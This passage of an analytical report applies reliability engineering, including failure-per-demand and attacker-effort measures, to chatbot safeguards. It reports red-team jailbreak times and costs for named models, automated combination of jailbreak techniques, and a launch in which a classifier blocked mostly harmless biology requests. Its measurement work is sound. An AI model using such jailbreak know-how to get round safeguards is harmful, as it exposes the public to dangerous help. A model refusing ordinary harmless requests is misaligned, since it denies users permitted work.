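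Counting incidents also requires classifying them. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared a list of security risks from the software-security organisation OWASP with a large collection of incidents sorted by a classifier. The classifier's *precision*, the share of incidents filed under a category that belong there, ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. The researchers had people label a comparison set without knowing the classifier's answers, so that its mistakes wouldn't influence them. A developer's auditors should work the same way.

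### Published figures

OpenAI's ChatGPT has the best-documented traffic of any large service. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reports a rise from 1 billion messages a day in December 2024 to more than 2.5 billion in mid-2025, or about 29,000 a second according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The newest daily total appears to be the 3 billion that OpenAI announced in August 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. By July 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user sends as many messages as before, the total is now above 4 billion a day. If one in a million of those were harmful, ChatGPT would receive more than 4,000 harmful messages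 a day.

Figures on harmful or sensitive use are scarcer and harder to compare. The next table includes OpenAI's estimates for mental health. These don't measure misuse, but they are among the few figures a developer has published that give the share of both users and messages for the same categories. The other rows come from Anthropic. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5.

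| What the company counted | Figure and unit | Detector | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: possible psychosis or mania, 2025 | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages | OpenAI's own detection system | Some false positives, accepted to catch more cases |
| ChatGPT: possible suicidal planning or intent, 2025 | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.05% of messages | The same | The same; the message figure also includes implicit signs |
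| ChatGPT: possible emotional reliance, 2025 | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages | The same | The same |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: flagged weapons content, December 2025 | 0.05% of queries | Probe and classifier | Includes false flags; misses unknown |
| Claude Fable 5: all safeguards at launch, June 2026 | Under 5% of sessions | Classifiers | Deliberately flags many harmless requests |
| Anthropic: bans, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million accounts | Detection and monitoring | Includes breaches unrelated to harmful requests |
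| Anthropic: reported child-abuse material, July–December 2025 | 5,005 pieces of content | File matching and classifiers | New material is harder to detect than known files |

OpenAI warns that its three estimates may change materially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on rare categories. In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimates also depend heavily on the unit, since the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages. These categories are already hard to measure at 0.01% to 0.05% of messages, so a hazard at one in a million will be far harder.

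#### When the detector changes

The share of traffic that Anthropic flags varies with the detector. Cunningham and colleagues report that four designs of classifier aimed at weapons content flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, while the system Anthropic published in 2025 flagged 0.38%. The traffic may also have differed, but this tenfold range is little evidence that the frequency of harmful requests varied as much.

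For several tests in the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Because they chose that rate in advance, it doesn't estimate how much of WildChat is harmful. Two of the classifier systems set this way flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, almost a twofold difference.

Fable 5 is a more extreme case. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most were harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had about 8% of its benchmark tasks diverted to another model, although these were test questions, not attempts at misuse. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology diversions by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*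 (2026). Anyone who measured demand by those diversions would have concluded that attempts at biological misuse had fallen by 85%. In September, Anthropic stated that the safeguards on the newer Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, so the same request could count as a demand on one model and not on the other.

Enforcement totals are no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). The total for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million, nearly eight times that of the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The increase could come from more users, better detection or waves of automated sign-ups, and the total doesn't separate them. One person may also hold many accounts, and Anthropic bans people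 for using its services from unsupported countries as well as for misuse.

Appeals are a poor guide to how many bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, about 52,000 users appealed their bans, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 (3.3%) of those bans. Only about one ban in 28 led to an appeal, and wrongly banned users may be much more or much less likely to appeal than other banned users.

Anthropic's reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 613 in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. For the first period, the company described using *hash-matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. This produces very few false matches but can't recognise a new image. For the second, it described using classifiers as well. Users may have uploaded more illegal material, but the broader detection would have increased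 the number of reports even if they hadn't.

### Whether there is a stable rate to measure

Better detectors and more reviewers would improve all these figures. Critics of the idea could still argue, for three reasons, that the rate of harmful requests doesn't exist in the form a plant calculation needs.

First, the text of a request does not show the user's intent. OpenAI describes signs of risk that are subtle, spread across several messages or hidden in ordinary conversation, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This rules out counting harmful requests by intent. It is a weaker objection to counting them by effect, because disguise then only makes the requests harder to detect.

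#### Demand that responds to the safeguards

The second reason, which is a bigger problem for the calculation, is that D may depend on the PFD. People who want harmful help can choose among services, and they have reason to choose one with weak safeguards. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and fails on 1% of them, or ten a day. If the PFD rises to 10%, multiplying it by the old demand rate predicts 100 failures a day. But if news of the weakness attracts attackers and demand rises to 5,000 requests a day, there will be 500 failures. The effect can also help the developer, since attackers may leave when the safeguards improve.

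Users who stay and keep trying change the count in the other direction. Suppose G users each repeat a request until it succeeds, and each message succeeds independently with probability p. Each user sends 1/p messages on average, so the demand rate by message is D = G/p, and the expected number of successes is

D × p = G.

If 10 users each retry until they succeed, a PFD of 10% produces about 100 messages and 10 successes, while a PFD of 1% produces about 1,000 messages and still 10 successes. Improving the safeguard tenfold therefore increases demand tenfold. The effect would be weaker in a real service, because most people presumably give up before their hundredth attempt and bans stop others.

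There seems to be no published measurement of how much the PFD affects the rate of harmful requests, but developers expect attackers to respond to safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues observe that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that Anthropic said making some of the model's hidden safeguards visible to users made them easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time. The low-demand calculation requires demands and failures to have independent causes, and an attacker who deliberately looks for weak safeguards violates that condition.

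#### Traffic that keeps changing

The third reason is that traffic changes quickly. ChatGPT's daily messages tripled in the eight months to August 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. New capabilities also attract new uses, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* names multimedia as the fastest-growing use. Pre-launch test traffic can help a developer predict what users will send, but Jones and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for changes over time.

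A publicised jailbreak is worse than ordinary growth in demand because it raises demand and the PFD together. Suppose a service receives 465 harmful requests a day for most of the year and its safeguards fail on 0.1% of them. On the ten days when a jailbreak circulates, demand rises to 20,000 a day and the safeguards fail on half. Over the year, average demand is 1,000 a day and the average daily PFD is about 1.5%, so multiplying the two averages gives roughly 5,400 failures. The true number is about 100,000, nearly all on those ten days.

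The multiplication leaves out the *covariance* of the two quantities, which is their tendency to rise together. A developer could correct the error by calculating failures separately for each day or by averaging the PFD over requests instead of days. Both corrections require knowing that the ten days happened and how many harmful requests arrived on them.

#### A rate for one hazard and one month

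A developer can ask about a specific kind of harmful request instead of seeking one overall rate for all purposes. For example, it could ask how many messages in October would have obtained detailed help with nerve agents from a particular model if that model had no safeguards. This question specifies the hazard, period, unit and criterion, and it has a definite answer even if nobody knows it exactly.

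The frequency of harmful requests is also easier to measure within a single topic. In the billion-message example, suppose all 1,000 harmful messages concern toxic chemicals, and a simple topic filter selects the 100,000 messages a day on that subject. If the filter catches all the harmful messages, they make up 1% of those selected. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of the selected messages would find about 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate the total to within about 20%. If they wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless messages as harmful, they would add only about 10 to the count. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI already uses a fast topic classifier to select messages about biology before running a check that takes more compute.

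This estimate covers only messages that the filter recognises as being about toxic chemicals. A request that calls its reagents food flavourings may never reach the reviewers, so the developer should treat the result as a lower limit and add an allowance for disguised requests. Random audits of the remaining traffic can set a loose upper limit on that allowance. The developer would then have a range, perhaps 800 to 60,000 harmful requests a day, and could tighten the upper limit by auditing more of that traffic.

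The three complaints about the demand rate have different answers. An overall rate is undefined until someone chooses a unit and a criterion, and even then it counts requests about fraud and nerve agents together. A rate for one hazard, counted by effect, is well defined but largely unmeasured. Developers could publish confirmed blocks and audited samples for each hazard, which would be much more informative than counts of flags or bans. However much they spend, though, the number of well-disguised requests may remain unknown.

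Instability in the rate of harmful requests matters mainly for prediction. Once a new jailbreak appears, a developer can't safely use last month's rate to predict next month's, though last month's figure is no less accurate than before. In a plant, one overpressure in ten years can remain a reasonable forecast as long as the equipment and its operation stay the same. A chatbot developer would have to estimate demand again after every new model, major change to the safeguards or widely shared jailbreak, and allow for a surge in harmful requests while making the new estimate.

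## Measuring the effort to get past safeguards instead

A PFD for chatbot safeguards depends on the mix of requests, which no developer can measure well. Security researchers have proposed instead measuring how much work an attacker must do before the protection fails. A developer can study this in a test without knowing how many attackers there are.

### Effort in place of time

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) adapted the idea from reliability engineering. It compared a security breach with a failure, a vulnerability with a fault, and the population of attackers with a product's conditions of use. Security ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US government's "Orange Book", graded the precautions developers had taken, and a higher level didn't guarantee fewer breaches. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure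 how a system behaves under attack instead.

Time was the hardest part of reliability to translate. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, they accept failure per demand as a convenient measure, because the frequency of demands shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of the protection itself. But a computer that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without an intentional breach, so its hours of operation are little evidence of security. They therefore replaced time with the attacker's *effort*, which can include hours, money, skill, and practice on a different system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

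R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends effort e. The chance that the attacker has succeeded by then is F(e) = 1 − R(e). For a chatbot, F(10 hours) = 5% would mean that one attacker in 20 gets past the safeguards within ten hours.

The simplest assumption is that each hour brings the same chance of success, however many hours have already failed. In that case R(e) = e^(−λe), and 100 attackers who spend one hour each are as dangerous as one who spends 100 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubt this. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes later hours less productive, but they also learn from failure, which has the opposite effect. The two effects might cancel out, but only experiments could establish that. R(e) may also level off above zero, in which case even unlimited effort would not guarantee a breach.

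To work out the number of breaches a year, an owner also needs to know how much effort attackers put in over time. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left this out because it is hard to measure, and because they thought it more natural to describe a system by its resistance to a stated effort than to average over everything attackers might do. Engineers separate PFD from the demand rate for a similar reason.

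They called their proposal tentative and suggested testing it with "tame" attackers. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed with two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward, reported in *Towards operational measures of computer security*. Measurement is still rough, and Cunningham and colleagues relied on red-teamers' own reports of how long each jailbreak took to develop.

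### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues apply the idea to a chatbot in their *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a specified level. The developer and its evidence are hypothetical. The safety case covers someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who tries to cause large-scale harm by one particular route.

To measure this effort, experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get them answered, in any order and wording. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Red-teamers may submit an answer every five minutes and learn its score. A real novice couldn't do this, so the test should underestimate the effort a novice needs.

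The developer measures account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. During the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team works out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that estimate to account for illegal methods the team can't use. If a new account takes three days and a red-teamer would have been banned four times, the penalty is 12 days.

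The timing of retraining on discovered jailbreaks also needs adjusting. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request on the list in an afternoon, but experts in the example judge that a novice could use no more than three answers a day. The developer therefore updates the safeguards in the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

The combined curves give E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. An *uplift model* converts this time into risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, as described earlier. The average chance of success is ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where p(t) is the probability that an attempt lasting time t causes the harm, and f(t) is experts' estimated distribution of how long actors persist. The uplift is this risk minus the risk with no assistant.

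Safeguards enter the calculation only as a delay. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards.

In an invented example, a novice needs 60 answers at two a day, and then has a 10% chance of causing the harm. This takes 30 days without safeguards and 75 with them, because evading them adds 45 days. There are ten attempts a year, of which half would continue for at least 30 days but only one in ten for 75. There would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successes a year without safeguards and 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 with them. If 0.04 successes a year would have happened with no assistant, the safeguards reduce the uplift, or the successes the assistant adds, from 0.46 to 0.06 a year.

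The safeguards in this example reduced the risk because most people gave up before getting past them, although nobody found them impossible to pass. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Two of the assumptions are that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes and that attempts are independent.

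### The one-month rule

An estimate made before release can quickly become wrong, because many more people look for jailbreaks after release. The hypothetical developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, and keeps red-teaming it afterwards. If the developer predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

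Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a developer would need to respond. They check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices partway through their attempts keep their progress and continue at the speed the unprotected assistant allows. Causing the harm still takes a long time, so with the example's parameters, the annual risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. A developer who responds within one month is in time.

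The rule works like a plant's limit on repair time when the equipment keeps running during the repair. The rule would be far too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. If news of the jailbreak attracted more people, the three months would shrink.

### PFD as an average over persistence

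The same calculation gives a PFD, with one actor's whole campaign as the demand. If F(t) is the chance of getting past the safeguards within time t, then

success per actor = ∫ F(t) f(t) dt.

The next table works through an invented case with three groups of actors.

| Actors stop after | Share of actors | Chance of success | Contribution to the PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
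| 10 hours | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |
| All actors | 100% | | 1.14% |

The PFD per actor is 1.14%, which is in the SIL 1 band. The most persistent 1% of actors account for 53% of the successes, so a developer who tested the safeguards only against the typical user, who tries for one hour, would find a failure rate of only 0.1%.

In this example, extrapolating from the one-hour result would underestimate the overall PFD. If the groups differed only in patience and each hour had the same chance of success as the first, the PFD would be about 0.27%, a quarter of the true figure. The true figure is higher because later hours are more productive, as they would be if attackers learned from their failures. To find that out, a developer has to let a fair number of red-teamers work for 100 hours. If only ten people try and all fail, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence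 only that the chance of success within 100 hours is below about 26%.

The average also doesn't show what would reduce the risk. Suppose the developer stops every persistent actor after ten hours by banning their account. The last group's chance of success falls to 5%, and the PFD falls by almost half, to 0.59%. If the safeguards instead failed for 1.14% of actors in the first few minutes and for nobody afterwards, the original PFD would be the same, but the bans would not reduce it.

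### How long the UK's testers took

The UK's AI Security Institute has published the best-known measurements of this kind. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every model it had tested, but that some had become much harder to break. One model took about ten minutes with a public attack the team already knew, while another, released six months later, took over seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives the same comparison as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

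The improvement was uneven. The team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. For the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment, such as in separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public jailbreaking competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

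Whether a PFD would reflect the change from ten minutes to seven hours depends on what counts as a demand. If a demand is a campaign by an expert team with no deadline, both models failed and each has a PFD of 100%. A test on a fixed list of known attacks might show a large improvement, since the list would include the public attack that broke the first model. But that test couldn't distinguish a model that takes seven hours to break from one that takes 700.

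A PFD per actor would reflect the change if enough people give up after the time needed to break the first model but before the time needed to break the second. Suppose actors have the persistence in the table and each needs exactly as long as the institute's team. All of them would break the first model, but only the 10% who continue for at least ten hours would break the second. The 40-fold increase in effort would then reduce the PFD tenfold. If everyone were willing to continue for ten hours, it wouldn't reduce the PFD at all.

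Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The times are for specialists, and a novice might need much longer. These specialists were also all on one team, whose methods improved over the same two years, so equal times for an old and a new model would not mean equally strong safeguards.

#### Figures from 2026

The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure and the earlier seven-hour figure aren't evidence of a decline, because they came from different models and perhaps different kinds of request.

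*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured effort in dollars instead. Their organisation, FAR.AI, built a tool that combines 67 known jailbreak techniques, and in July 2026 used it to try 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even when an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations.

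Timm and colleagues use the same reasoning as for failure-free tests to calculate, with 95% confidence, that a universal jailbreak for one area, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 to find. The formula gives the average cost of a random search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. The team also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the figure doesn't cover them. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case may have up to $30,000, so they could afford $14,200.

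### Objections to measuring effort

How long actors would keep trying is largely guesswork. Clymer and colleagues would survey experts, but experts have little evidence because people who plan large-scale harm rarely disclose how many weeks they would spend on it. The estimate for the rarest, most persistent actors matters most. In the table, if only 0.1% of actors continued for 100 hours and the rest of the 100-hour group stopped after one hour, the PFD would be 0.60%, in the SIL 2 band. If 3% continued that long, with fewer stopping after one hour, it would be 2.3%. Conservative estimates reduce the danger of approving an unsafe model, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution means "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

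A developer can avoid part of this problem by publishing the effort curve without averaging it, as Littlewood and colleagues preferred. Readers could then supply their own estimates of persistence. But to decide whether to release the model, someone must still choose an estimate, or at least specify how much effort is enough.

Shared jailbreaks are a more serious problem. Littlewood and colleagues define E as the effort needed for the first breach through a particular vulnerability, and note that many more breaches may follow with little effort. If 5% of the actors in the table find a working jailbreak online and succeed at once, the PFD per actor rises from 1.14% to 6.1%, even though inventing a jailbreak is as hard as before. Clymer and colleagues therefore let their red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks with a novice's budget. Their effort curve includes the effort of finding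 someone else's attack, but it is valid only until a better attack appears, so they need continuous testing.

Automation also reduces the effort an attack takes. An attacker with FAR.AI's tool needs money but very little patience, so the persistence distribution for people typing prompts by hand no longer applies. Timm and colleagues caution that their prices assume access to the tool. For people without it, the prices indicate which models are harder to break, but not what breaking them would cost. Once someone releases such a tool, though, nobody else has to build one. A developer could include the tool in its own red-team tests, but to know how long the results will last, it would have to predict tools that nobody has released yet.

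The effort needed to get past one model's safeguards may not matter to someone who can use another model, and in FAR.AI's test the costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. In the uplift model, if competing assistants count as part of the world without the developer's own assistant, their weak safeguards raise the existing risk and so reduce the uplift that the developer has to justify. Each company could then show a small uplift while the total risk stayed high.

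### The case for doing without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that for systems built on language models, engineers should rely mainly on methods that need no probabilities. The usual alternative, *probabilistic risk analysis*, lists every harmful event i, estimates its yearly frequency fᵢ and its consequence cᵢ, and adds up the products:

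risk = Σ fᵢ cᵢ.

They consider this impractical because the systems are too new and complex for anyone to list all the events or estimate their frequencies, particularly when adversaries adapt.

One catalogue lists more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. Some are design features, such as safety margins, several different filters, or a safe state that the system enters when something unusual happens. Others help people detect and contain an attack, or find weaknesses before release, for example by working out what would happen if each part of the system failed. Strategies against intelligent adversaries include decoys, deception and unpredictable defences.

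The argument from incomplete lists is convincing for AI risk as a whole but weaker for a single hazard and a single route to harm, which is why Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to one of each. They must still first claim that the assistant can't raise the risk above the threshold by any other route, and their evidence for this is expert judgement. The incomplete list is therefore still a problem, but in a part of the argument that contains no numbers.

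Calculating a probability can be useful even when the data is too poor to trust a precise figure. The invented 1.14% is useless as a forecast, but calculating it shows that the result depends mostly on the persistent 1% and that early bans could halve it. Clymer and colleagues defend their "toy model" by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Gutfraind and Bier partly agree, since they expect engineers to move towards probabilities as data accumulates, and their catalogue includes choosing between actions by estimated probability.

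The best reason for their position is that adversaries adapt. A second filter or a plan for withdrawing the model is useful under many assumptions about attackers, whereas an estimated frequency holds only if attackers behave as predicted.

Their evidence that the strategies work is thin. It comes from a project to reduce false statements by a system that answers questions from a knowledge base. Reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and found that the team had already considered or used another 31%. These figures measure how many ideas were useful, not how many failures they prevented, and the project didn't cover attacks. The appeal to nuclear safety isn't a reason to reject probabilities, since nuclear engineers also rate protection systems by PFD.

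A developer also can't tell from a list of strategies when the safeguards are good enough. Gutfraind and Bier themselves warn that adding overlapping safety systems increases cost and complexity and can introduce new kinds of failure, as in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A developer choosing between a third classifier and stricter identity checks needs some estimate of what each would achieve.

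A minimum standard can settle some decisions without a full risk estimate. Timm and colleagues propose that no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak techniques should reliably produce help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A developer can test for that without estimating how many attackers exist or how long they persist. Failing the test is good evidence that the safeguards are worse than they could be, because other companies already use defences that pass. Timm and colleagues stress that passing doesn't guarantee security.
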